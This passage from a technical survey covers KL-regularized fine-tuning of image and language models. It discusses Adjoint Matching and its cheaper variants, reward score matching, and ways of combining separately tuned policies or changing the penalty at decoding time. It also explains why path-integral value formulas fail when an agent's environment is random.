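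They tested the method on a text-to-image flow matching model, using 40,000 training prompts and the preference model ImageReward. The table shows results without sampling noise, after roughly equal training times. HPS v2 is a second preference model, not used in training. ClipScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt. DRaFT-1 improves the reward by differentiating it through the last sampling step and has no KL penalty.

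| Method | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DPO | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Older adjoint method, β = 1/12,500 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 reached about the same preference score, but Adjoint Matching kept more of the model's diversity. It also let the developer control the trade-off between preference score and diversity through β, whereas DRaFT-1 requires choosing when to stop training. The older adjoint method used the same objective and β but made less progress in the same time, so the algorithm mattered as well as the objective.

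### Reducing the cost

Simulation takes up much of the training time in Adjoint Matching. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each training iteration took 16.7 seconds to generate the paths and another 34.7 seconds to carry the gradients back. The backward pass is slow because every step differentiates the large reference network.

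Efficient Adjoint Matching replaces the reference drift with one proportional to x. The derivative of this drift is a single known number at each time, so propagating the gradient backward takes one multiplication.

The new passive dynamics no longer produce realistic images. They end in a plain normal distribution, p_simple. To compensate, the method adds log(p_ref(x)/p_simple(x)) to the scaled reward r(x)/β, where p_ref is the reference model's distribution of images. Tilting p_simple by the new total gives

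p_simple · (p_ref/p_simple) · exp(r/β) = p_ref · exp(r/β),

which is the original target. The preference for realistic images has moved from the dynamics into the reward. The method needs only the gradient of log p_ref, which it can estimate from the pretrained network. Shin and colleagues prove that the optimal paths also stay the same.

Another shortcut saves more time by generating each finished image in 10 steps without noise and then adding noise to it directly. This gives a noisy image for any time t without storing a path, but the shortcut is exact only when the model is already optimal. The optimum is therefore a fixed point of the algorithm, but nothing guarantees that training will reach it.

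In their test, the new method reached a final score of 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours, while the original reached 23.00 in 64. The scores come from PickScore, the preference model they used as the reward. Cutting the original method from 40 steps to 10 didn't help, because it then needed 80 GPU-hours to reach 23.03. The new method also reduced the backward pass to 0.4 seconds and its peak memory from 73.6 to 1.6 gigabytes.

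The simpler drift adds a new setting, the variance of p_simple, which affects the results. PickScore was 22.53 with a variance of 0.002, 23.16 with 0.02 and 21.97 with 1. Images also matched their prompts slightly less closely than with the original method (CLIPScore of 0.252 versus 0.259).

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues save computation by carrying the gradient back only through the last part of the path, where they find the reward signal is concentrated. If an image's content is mostly settled at high noise levels, early in the path, this shortcut should work better for rewards about appearance than for rewards about content.

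### Which steps receive the reward signal?

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee and colleagues show that Adjoint Matching, DRaFT, policy-gradient methods and several others all train the network toward the same kind of target. This target is the reference model's score (the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image) plus an estimate of ∇log z. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate ∇log z and how strongly they apply the estimate at each time.

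Some methods use the reward's gradient at a prediction of the finished image. This prediction is an average over all the images that the noisy one could become, so its reward can be misleading when there is a lot of noise. Suppose each image is a single number, and a noisy image is equally likely to become −1 or +1. Both have a reward of 1, while 0 has a reward of 0. The prediction is 0, so the method estimates a reward of 0 even though both possible outcomes have a reward of 1.

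Many of these methods weaken the reward signal at high noise levels, where the error is largest. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier evaluations largely hid this weakness because they mostly rewarded attractive images. When Lee and colleagues trained with prompts that also required the right content, performance dropped sharply. The reward rose substantially faster when they instead took gradients at the finished image and strengthened the signal at high noise levels, and the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model remained competitive.

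Other methods need only the reward's value. They multiply the random noise added at one step by the reward of the resulting image, then average over several images. If noise in one direction tends to produce better images, the average points in that direction. Kappen's 2005 paper contains a similar estimator, which weights the noise by exp(r/β) instead of r. When rewards vary little compared with β, dividing the r-weighted average by β gives about the same result. These methods work with any reward, including one from a program that counts objects, but their estimates are especially noisy near the end of sampling.

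More computation at the right steps can reduce this noise. The sampler can branch, finishing the same noisy image several times and comparing the results. For GenEval, a benchmark that mainly tests content, Lee and colleagues concentrated the branches at high noise levels. Their model scored 0.97 with an estimated one-fifth of the training needed by an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO. They took TempFlow-GRPO's results from a published graph instead of rerunning it, so the speedup is approximate.

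In a two-dimensional test with a known exact answer, following each path to the end removed the bias from the estimate, but with few samples, stopping early and predicting the rest was often more accurate. Subtracting the average reward, as with the baselines discussed earlier, reduced the error without extra computation. Lee and colleagues caution that their changes don't stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward.

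### Learning the value from the differential equation

Since the optimal value stays fixed during training, *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?* (Mou, 2025) proposes learning z from the reference model's samples by approximately solving the linear equation. The optimal drift then follows from the gradient of z.

The simplest way to learn z is to predict exp(r(X₁)/β) from X_t by ordinary regression, but the targets are noisy even if the fitted function is exactly right, because the same noisy image can become many different images. Mou's method uses exp(r/β) as the target only for finished images. At earlier times, it fits the function to satisfy the differential equation as closely as possible on average. As the fitted function approaches the true z, the errors in the equation shrink, and so does the main source of statistical noise.

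Mou proves that the resulting error is at most a constant times the error of the best available function, plus terms that shrink as the number of samples grows. Ordinary regression has this kind of guarantee, but reinforcement learning with approximate values generally needs much stronger assumptions to get one. Because the equation for z is linear, the method can solve the problem with a series of least-squares fits, without simulating the fine-tuned model.

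The guarantee requires a convex set of candidate functions, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the constants in its bound depend on β. The noise must also stay between two positive limits throughout sampling, whereas the memoryless schedule starts at infinity and ends at zero. Mou keeps the starting distribution fixed, so the starting-point bias still applies unless the sampler's output is independent of its starting point. A long diffusion with bounded noise could nearly meet both requirements, because the final sample would contain little information about X₀.

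Han and colleagues prove convergence for a different algorithm, which alternates between computing the current model's value and improving the drift. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round if the penalty weight β is large enough. A strong penalty makes the problem at each step concave, so it has only one peak. The proof may not cover experiments with penalties as weak as those in the Adjoint Matching tests.

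Fine-tuning a larger image model takes more memory, which is another reason to learn a value separately. For this reason, *Value Matching* proposes a way to adapt large models without reward gradients. Q♯ similarly keeps the value network separate from the language model it guides.

*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* describes a method that solves the control problem without explicitly learning a value function. It starts from an equation for how a flow model's velocity changes as the reward tilts the distribution of images. For a small tilt, the change is the covariance between the velocity and the reward. For example, if a noisy image could move toward images on the left or the right, and those on the right earn more reward, the velocity shifts to the right.

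The main methods need different things from the developer:

| Method | Reward gradients | Simulation during training | Learned value function | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | Yes | 40 noisy steps and a backward pass | No | HPS v2 score rose from 17.9 to 24.5 |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching | Yes | 10 steps without noise | No | Similar quality to Adjoint Matching in a quarter of the GPU-hours |
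| Reward Score Matching, with gradients | Yes | Generation of finished images | No | Faster reward gains than earlier gradient methods |
| Reward Score Matching, without gradients | No | Several branches from selected steps | No | GenEval score of 0.97 at about a fifth of the estimated cost |
| Mou's regression | No | None beyond reference samples | Yes | Error guarantee similar to that of regression |

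The results in the last column come from different models, rewards and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only Efficient Adjoint Matching is compared directly with Adjoint Matching here, and its advantage depends on having a differentiable reward. If the reward comes from a program or a human rating, the developer has to either use a method that needs only reward values or first train a differentiable model to predict the reward.

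## Can separately trained objectives be combined?

Suppose a developer has tuned one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for brevity, using the same reference model and the same β, and wants a single model that reflects both. In theory, the developer can combine the two policies without further training, but the formula depends on the goal. The developer averages the policies' probabilities if the new model only has to do well on one objective or the other, and multiplies the probabilities if the rewards are to be added. Averaging works token by token, provided the weights change as the response is generated. Multiplying is exact only for complete responses, although most practical methods do it token by token.

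### Satisfying either objective

Because the linear Bellman equation is linear, a weighted sum of its solutions is also a solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), used this fact to combine controllers. The separate problems must have the same passive dynamics, the same β and the same rewards along the way, and differ only in their final rewards r_i. Suppose the final reward r of a new problem satisfies

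exp(r/β) = Σ_i w_i · exp(r_i/β)

for some positive weights w_i. Then the desirability of every final state is a weighted sum of its desirabilities in the old problems. All earlier desirabilities depend linearly on the final ones, so z(s) = Σ_i w_i · z_i(s) holds in every state. Substituting this into the token rule gives

π*(a|s) = Σ_i m_i(s) · π_i(a|s), where m_i(s) = w_i · z_i(s) / Σ_j w_j · z_j(s).

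In mixture composition, the new optimal policy is a weighted average of the old ones, and each policy gets more weight in states from which its objective is easier to achieve.

The combined reward is close to the higher of the separate rewards. With two objectives, equal weights and β = 0.1, a response with rewards of 1 and 0 gets a combined reward of 0.93, while a response with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. This suits cases where meeting either goal is enough, such as two acceptable formats for an answer. It is usually wrong for helpfulness and safety, because a dangerous answer could score well just by being helpful.

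Kappen's particle with two slits is an example of mixture composition. A controller that aims only for the slit at +1 has a drift of (1 − x)/T, where T is the time left, and one that aims only for the slit at −1 has a drift of (−1 − x)/T. With the particle at 0.5 and two units of time left, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the weighted average drift is −0.13, as calculated earlier. With half a unit left, the nearer slit has a weight of 0.88 and the average is +0.52.

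Todorov also combined two controllers for a simulated arm, each reaching for a different target. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course. With targets closer together or less steep final costs, it would have blended the two movements.

In *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) combine solutions to old tasks to solve new ones. Their simulated arm, given solutions for reaching individual points, could reach for a rectangle without further learning. If a new task isn't an exact combination of the old ones, they choose the weights that bring Σ_i w_i · exp(r_i/β) as close as possible to exp(r/β). Todorov tried a similar approximation on a problem with 24,520 interior states. Between 40 and 70 components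 were enough for a good solution in most states, but near the boundary the approximate desirability sometimes became negative, which leaves the value undefined.

For text, we can update the weights using Bayes' theorem, where each weight is the probability that policy i wrote the text so far. After the model adds token a, the new weight m_i(s + a) is proportional to m_i(s) · π_i(a|s). We therefore need the optimal value under each objective only at the prompt, to set the initial weights. It is even simpler to pick one policy at random using the initial weights and let it write the whole response, which gives the same distribution. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights gives a different result, since a policy keeps its full weight even if it would almost never have written the text so far.

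### Adding the rewards

Developers more often want to maximize a weighted sum of rewards, Σ_i w_i · r_i. For a complete response, the ratio π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) equals exp(r_i(x, y)/β) up to a constant, so the tilted distribution for the summed reward is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i).

This is product composition, which requires each policy's probabilities but not the reward models. If the weights sum to one, π_ref cancels and leaves a weighted geometric mean of the policies. If each policy has its own coefficient β_i, the exponents become w_i · β_i/β.

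A response has a high probability in the product only if it has a reasonable probability under every policy. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use KL divergence to compare products and mixtures. When the weights add up to one, the product is the distribution π that minimizes the weighted average of KL(π ‖ π_i), which is large if π often gives responses that some policy almost rules out. The mixture minimizes the weighted average of KL(π_i ‖ π), which is large if π leaves out responses that some policy often gives.

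Product composition therefore favors compromises, even useless ones. Suppose each of Kappen's slits had its own quadratic penalty on the particle's distance from it. The average of the two penalties is smallest halfway between the slits, where the particle would hit the wall.

### Why multiplying next-token probabilities is inexact

To sample from the product, we need a rule for the next token. A small example shows that we get the wrong distribution if we raise each policy's next-token probabilities to its power in the product, multiply them, and rescale the results to sum to one.

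Let β = 1, and suppose the reference model has four equally likely responses, Aa, Ab, Ba and Bb. Responses starting with A are excellent on one objective and worthless on the other, while those starting with B are good on both. We want the optimal policy for the average of the two rewards.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Exact optimum for the average | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
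| Aa | ln 9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Ab | 0 | ln 9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Ba | ln 5 | ln 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Bb | ln 5 | ln 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The average reward is ln 3 for the first two responses and ln 5 for the others, so the exact optimum starts with A with probability 3/(3 + 5) = 0.375. But each separate policy starts with A half the time, because it can then put more probability on the response that its own objective rewards more. The token-by-token product also starts with A half the time. After A, one policy gives more probability to a and the other gives more to b by the same margin, so these differences cancel and the product is the same as the reference model.

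With a weaker penalty, the token-by-token product can have a lower average reward than the reference model. At β = 0.1, each policy starts with A 99.4% of the time, and so does the token-by-token product. The exact optimum starts with B 99.4% of the time. The average reward is 1.10 for the token-by-token product, 1.35 for the reference model and 1.61 for the exact optimum.

The token-by-token rule leaves out how well the policies agree about the rest of the response. For weights that add up to one, we can measure this agreement with

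G(s) = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|s)^(w_i),

where the sum is over all completions y of the prefix s. With positive weights, G is 1 if the policies would continue in the same way, and it falls toward zero as they diverge. The exact rule is

π*(a|s) ∝ Π_i π_i(a|s)^(w_i) · G(s + a).

In the example at β = 1, G is 2 · √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying the equal probabilities of A and B by these factors gives 0.3 and 0.5, so A's probability is 0.375 after rescaling.

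The same factor appears in the combined value, V*(s) = Σ_i w_i · V*_i(s) + β · log G(s). When the weights are positive, log G(s) is never positive, so averaging the separate values overestimates the value of the combined problem. Each V*_i(s) is calculated as if the rest of the response will serve objective i, but one response may not be able to serve every objective this well.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) identifies this problem in robot control, where earlier work had combined controllers by averaging their Q-values. It proves that the correction satisfies its own recursive equation and is related to the Rényi divergence between the controllers in future states. A robot can learn the correction from the same experience as the original tasks, but it differs for each weighting and is much harder to estimate for more than two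 tasks. The paper also gives a more cautious method, which takes, for each action, the highest value that any existing policy would achieve on the new task. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as every existing one, but it can miss a compromise that none of them would pursue.

For a language model, a value network like the one in Q♯ could supply the missing term, but the developer would have to train it on the combined reward.

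Chan and colleagues measured the error with GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it one prompt about a favorite physicist and another about a favorite author, and looked for completions that were likely under both. Among 200 completions, token-by-token multiplication gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Generic first words like "a" are likely after either prompt, even when the finished phrase isn't. They then compared both sets of results with those from a prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The correlation was 0.958 for the product of complete-response probabilities and 0.090 for the token-by-token version. This was one pair of prompts on a small model, so other cases may show a smaller difference.

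Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, described earlier. Each particle (an unfinished response) draws its next token from the token-by-token product, and the algorithm multiplies the particle's weight by the sum used to rescale the probabilities. In the example, particles that start with A have a weight of 0.6 and the others have a weight of 1, so resampling reduces the share of A to 0.375. The method needs many particles because it makes this correction only after a particle has drawn A. In their tests on several text generation tasks, products consistently did better than averages of probabilities, and using more particles could improve the results further.

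### Combining language models during generation

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding, which multiplies next-token probabilities and picks the token with the highest result. A user can change the weights for each request without retraining.

Their theorem shows that the complete response with the highest product is also the most probable one under the reference model among those whose combined reward exceeds some threshold. Finding that response would require a search over all responses, so the method approximates it by picking one token at a time. In the example at β = 0.1, it would pick A, even though both of the responses with the highest product start with B.

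The method still worked well in practice. With three equally weighted objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor), its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the separate models' parameters. When balancing harmlessness against humor, it did worse than a model trained directly on the combined reward. The method always picks the top token, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Its position relative to the reward–KL frontier therefore can't be determined from the rewards alone.

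Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested more directly whether token-by-token multiplication predicts the result of training. They fine-tuned small language models on separate rewards, combined the models, and compared them with a single model trained on the combined reward. On math problems with rewards for correctness and length, the combined models came within 1.3 percentage points of the single model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best model trained on only one reward could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

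They also measured KL divergence from the trained model. When the separate models had learned from their own samples, the combination was closer to the trained model than the reference model was in all 43 cases. When they had learned by DPO from fixed responses, it was closer in only 13 of 32 cases. The rewards were still similar, so a combination can earn the right reward without matching the trained model's distribution.

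For rewards computed by a program, the formula alone produced too weak a change, so Hamidieh and colleagues had to strengthen that change. Their training methods ignore the scale of the reward, so training on an average of several rewards moves a model about as far from the reference model as training on a single reward. Averaging the separate models' changes produces a smaller move because the changes partly cancel. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't test the exact formula.

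The same approach can sometimes predict the effect of a reward that isn't a sum of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues fit the new reward with a weighted sum of the models' log-ratios to the reference model, then check the fit on held-out responses. They count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the reward gain from training and is no closer to the trained model than the reference model is. Among rewards with a good fit, 3 of 23 predictions failed, compared with 15 of 27 among the rest. A good fit is possible more often than one might expect because the models' behavior varied less than their rewards did. The log-ratios of 20 models had about half as many effective dimensions as the 20 rewards.

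*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights from a user's feedback instead of setting them to the user's preference weights. It assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features, and that what happens next depends only on a limited stretch of recent text. It then proves that all optimal Q-values are also linear in those features. As a result, with enough separately trained policies, for each user some weighted sum of the policies' Q-values gives the optimal policy.

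A few policies may not be enough. In the four-response example, each policy has the same Q-value for A as for B, so no weighted sum of the Q-values can make the combined policy start with A 37.5% of the time. Chow and colleagues' bound on the KL error shrinks to zero when the policies cover all the relevant directions, but they acknowledge that their bound on lost performance does not. Their description of the method as arbitrarily close to full fine-tuning is therefore hard to justify.

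### Changing the penalty after training

Product composition also lets a developer change β without retraining. Dividing β by λ has the same effect as multiplying the reward by λ, so

π*_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π*_β(y|x)^λ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this for complete responses and proposed a token-by-token approximation called DeRa. It adds λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 gives the tuned model, while a higher λ approximates tuning with a weaker penalty.

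This approximation leaves out the same future term. For the question of whether 91 is prime, the optimal policy at β = 1 starts with "Definitely" 61% of the time. Halving β should raise this to 79%, but the token-by-token rule gives only 70%. The rule doesn't account for the weaker penalty also making the second word more accurate, which makes "Definitely" a better start. It gives exact probabilities for the second word because nothing comes after it.

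Liu and colleagues found that DeRa behaved very similarly to models retrained at the corresponding β. In one example, they asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0, refused with a warning at λ = 1, and began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so they suggest using DeRa to find promising values of β and retraining only at those.

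### Averaging the weights of the networks

It would take less computation to average the parameters of the separate models and run the resulting network, which is called a rewarded soup. The theory gives no general reason for this to work, because the optimum is a product of probabilities, and a network's probabilities are a complicated function of its parameters. Shi and colleagues show that under a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a combined reward need not correspond to any average of the separate models' parameters.

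If the models differ only in their last linear layer, averaging their parameters also averages their logits, which is the same as multiplying their next-token probabilities. The averaged model then omits the same future term as that product, but has no further error. This equivalence does not hold when training changes earlier layers.

Experiments support this. Besides Shi and colleagues' comparison, Liu and colleagues found that averaging parameters instead of logits reduced DeRa's performance. Hamidieh and colleagues found that training on different rewards changed the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, even when the changes in behavior overlapped. Similarity in parameters is therefore a poor guide to similarity in policies. Averaging parameters may still be reasonable when running several models is too expensive.

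### Combining image models

Mixture composition carries over exactly to diffusion models. As with the two slits, the optimal added drift is an average of the separate drifts, with weights proportional to w_i · z_i(x, t) for the current noisy image x. Computing these weights requires value estimates at every noise level, but the developer can avoid this by picking one model at random for each image.

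For added rewards, the usual shortcut is to average the separate models' drifts, or equivalently their scores, with fixed weights at each noise level. This has the same flaw as multiplying next-token probabilities. Let G(x, t) be the overlap between the models' distributions of finished images, given the noisy image x. For weights that add up to one, the exact drift is

u*(x, t) = Σ_i w_i · u*_i(x, t) + σ(t)² · ∇log G(x, t).

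The last term steers sampling away from noisy images that the separate models would turn into very different pictures. Hamidieh and colleagues derive the corresponding term for a network that predicts the finished image. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the reward was a · x, G doesn't depend on x, so averaging the drifts is exact. In general, the term is likely to matter most at high noise levels, since near the end of sampling the current image almost determines the finished one.

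In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) use the shortcut to change β for image models. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, and the weighted product of two normal distributions is again normal. If both have the same variance, the new mean is λ times the tuned model's mean plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and the variance stays the same. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL at six values of β and used each version to imitate the others. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error in PickScore was 0.0004, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0014 in the scores. This shows that the average reward was about right, but not that the images had the right distribution.

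Raising λ well above 1 produced visible artifacts. Manujith and colleagues warn that the variance formula can fail in this range. But it can't fail if both models use the same noise schedule, because the variance then never changes. In that case, the artifacts must come from the weaker penalty or from the missing term.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) claim in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* to combine models without approximation error. Their sampler uses the same formulas as DeRaDiff, as they point out, so the claim depends on a different objective. At each step, they maximize the expected final reward minus a KL penalty for that step, where the expected reward assumes that the pretrained model will complete the remaining steps. This expected reward is a plain average, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values,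 which makes multiplying the step-by-step distributions exact.

But this step-level objective differs from the one the tilted distribution maximizes because, like Controlled Decoding, it ignores the steering of later steps. In the four-response example at β = 1, under the first reward alone, the average reward is ln 3 after A and ln 5 after B, so the step-level policy starts with A 37.5% of the time, while the true optimum does so half the time. Combining the two step-level policies gives the right answer for the average of the two rewards, but only because that average doesn't depend on the second letter. The method removes the error from combining the policies by accepting an error in each one.

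The proof also assumes that each separate model is optimal for the step-level objective. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the models with DPOK, an existing method that optimizes the reward of the finished image, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they tested. The combined model still did better than a rewarded soup. With equal weights, it scored 0.61 for matching the prompt and 0.26 for visual quality, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for the soup. The combined model took 10 seconds per image instead of 5 because it had to run two networks.

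### Using several reference models

A developer may also want to stay close to more than one reference model, for example one that is good at code and another that is good at conversation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences with weights α_i that add up to one. For each prompt,

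Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ π_ref,i) = KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log Σ_y Π_i π_ref,i(y|x)^(α_i),

where π_geo is the normalized geometric mean of the reference models' response probabilities. The last term doesn't depend on π. The problem is therefore equivalent to one with a single reference model, and the optimum is π_geo tilted by exp(r/β).

For example, suppose one reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, π_geo gives each a probability of 0.5. The last term adds 0.51 nats to the penalty of every policy, because no policy can be close to both reference models. If either model gave a response zero probability, the combined policy could never produce it.

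An earlier method maximized a lower bound on this objective and produced a harmonic mean, which penalizes disagreement more heavily than the geometric mean does. Before rescaling, a response with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.2 under the geometric mean and 0.16 under the harmonic mean.

Multiplying the reference models' next-token probabilities would not reproduce π_geo, for the same reason as before. Training avoids this problem because the developer can compute the log-ratio to each reference model separately and average the results. This gives the exact penalty without the need to compute π_geo.

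## What fails when the environment is random or the penalty is not KL?

An agent that searches the web, runs code or talks to a user chooses its own messages but not the replies. Predictable replies, such as a calculator's answer, cause no difficulty because each message still leads to exactly one next state. But a user's answer or a live search result is random, and the agent can't change the probabilities of those replies by accepting a larger KL penalty. The Bellman equation is then no longer linear, even though the penalty is still KL.

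### Where the average belongs

Suppose the agent writes a message a in state s and receives a reply o with probability P(o|s, a). Write s + a + o for the resulting state. If the reward comes only at the end, the optimal value of sending the message is a plain average over replies:

Q*(s, a) = Σ_o P(o|s, a) · V*(s + a + o).

The optimal value of the state is then

V*(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β).

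The average over replies happens before the exponential, and the average over messages happens after it. In terms of desirability, this gives

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · Π_o z(s + a + o)^P(o|s, a).

The replies enter the equation through a weighted geometric mean, whose powers make the equation nonlinear, so the path-integral formula no longer follows. The optimal policy is still π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β). The linear equation also still holds from token to token within a message, where nothing outside the model intervenes.

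### A sure reward and a gamble

Let β = 0.1, and suppose the reference model chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

The path-integral formula averages exp(r/β) over outcomes, which gives the gamble a desirability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × e¹⁰ = 4,406. The correct equation averages the reward before exponentiating, which gives e² = 7.4. The sure action has a desirability of e⁵ = 148 under both.

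| | Path-integral formula | Correct equation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gambling | 97% | 5% |
| Expected reward | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| KL from the reference model (nats) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Value according to the calculation | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Value the policy actually achieves | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The reference model has an expected reward of 0.35 and no penalty, so the path-integral policy is worse than no fine-tuning. The value of 0.77 is also impossible, because no policy can have an expected reward above 0.5.

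Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. Filtering transcripts has the same flaw. If a developer keeps each of the reference model's transcripts with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and trains on the agent's actions in them, the new policy will gamble 97% of the time, because the filter favors gambles that happened to turn out well.

The path-integral formula overestimates an action's value by roughly the variance in the action's reward due to luck, divided by 2β. At β = 1, it gives the gamble a probability of 45%, close to the correct 43%. As β approaches zero, its estimate of each action's value approaches the reward of the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

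This affects two methods described earlier. Q♯ computes desirabilities in this way, so it would favor gambles if it guided an agent through random replies. A*-PO would overestimate the prompt's value, but with strictly on-policy samples that value is only a baseline, so the expected gradient would still be correct.

### Assuming control over luck

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the error through the Bayesian interpretation. Conditioning on a good outcome changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the agent's actions. In the example, the tilted distribution raises the chance of winning the gamble from 20% to 99.98%. The calculation subtracts a KL penalty of 1.61 nats for this change, or 0.16 in reward, which is why the gamble appears to be worth 0.84. Todorov's controller could change the odds this way,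 but an agent can't because it controls only its own actions.

Levine restores the correct equation by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy. In Bayesian terms, this is variational inference restricted to distributions the agent can produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends the same correction.

Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback–Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, show what the assumption requires of a physical controller. If random noise is added to the control signal, an ordinary controller can't reduce the resulting uncertainty about the next state. They prove that a controller that knew the noise in advance could reach Todorov's optimum by cancelling it.

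Their alternative removes the noise from the system and has the controller supply all of the randomness. The passive dynamics are then the same system driven by random inputs, and the linear equation is exact. They used this to balance a simulated pole on a cart, estimating desirabilities from 20,000 sampled paths. Single-turn text generation already has this structure, but an agent that interacts with unpredictable users doesn't.

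### Making the equation linear by changing the objective

Dvijotham and Todorov's extension to Rényi divergences keeps the equation linear for controllers that care about risk. Let R be the total reward minus the control costs along a trajectory. Their controller maximizes

−(β/α) · log E[exp(−α · R/β)].

For small α, this is approximately the average of R minus α/(2β) times its variance. A positive α therefore makes the controller risk-averse, and a negative α makes it risk-seeking. The control cost at each step is β times

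D_α(p ‖ u) = log(Σ_s′ p(s′|s)^α · u(s′|s)^(1−α)) / (α(α − 1)),

which becomes the usual KL(u ‖ p) as α approaches 0 and the reverse, KL(p ‖ u), as α approaches 1. The quantity z_α = exp((1 − α) · V/β) then satisfies

z_α(s) = exp((1 − α) · r(s)/β) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · z_α(s′).

This is the old linear equation with β/(1 − α) in place of β, so the path-integral formula and mixture composition still apply. A risk-averse controller therefore computes its values as if the penalty were stronger, which gives less weight to rare high rewards, but it still multiplies each passive probability by exp(V/β) with the original β. In the example, the probability of gambling falls from 97% at α = 0 to 86% at α = 0.5, 29% at α = 0.8 and 5% at α = 1.

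The last figure matches the correct policy only because the example has a single decision. At α = 1, the value of a state is the plain average reward under the passive dynamics, which ignores any later steering by the controller. Controlled Decoding uses this same rule for single-turn text, so it is optimal for a risk-averse objective but not for the one that fine-tuning is supposed to maximize.

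Risk aversion also doesn't remove the original assumption, because the controller still chooses the probabilities of all outcomes. Dvijotham and Todorov show that a positive α is equivalent to a game in which an adversary sees the controller's choice and then changes the transition probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. As α rises, the adversary becomes stronger relative to the controller.

One test of the method used a simulated object moving over two hills, with lower costs near the tops. One hill was slightly taller but steeper, so a small push could send the object down it. The risk-seeking controller kept the object more often on the taller hill, and the risk-averse controller kept it more often on the lower, broader hill. With the neutral controller, the object spent almost equal time on each.

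*Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, presents a later version that allows noise the controller can't influence. The controller and an adversary each shift the probabilities of the control signals, and the environment then responds at random. At the solution, the adversary exactly cancels the controller's changes, so the value is the average reward under the passive policy, and the equation is linear in the value itself, without exponentiation.

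For a language agent, this would mean running the reference model in the real environment, averaging the rewards that follow each message, and multiplying the message's probability by exp(average reward/β). The rule handles luck correctly, so the agent picks the gamble 5% of the time. But it assumes an adversary that would undo all later improvements, so it undervalues messages that pay off only if the agent follows them up well. On the car-on-a-hill problem, the policies looked very similar to those from the original theory. That test checked that the method behaves sensibly, but it didn't measure how much performance is lost by assuming an adversary when the noise is uncontrollable.

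### How agent training handles random replies

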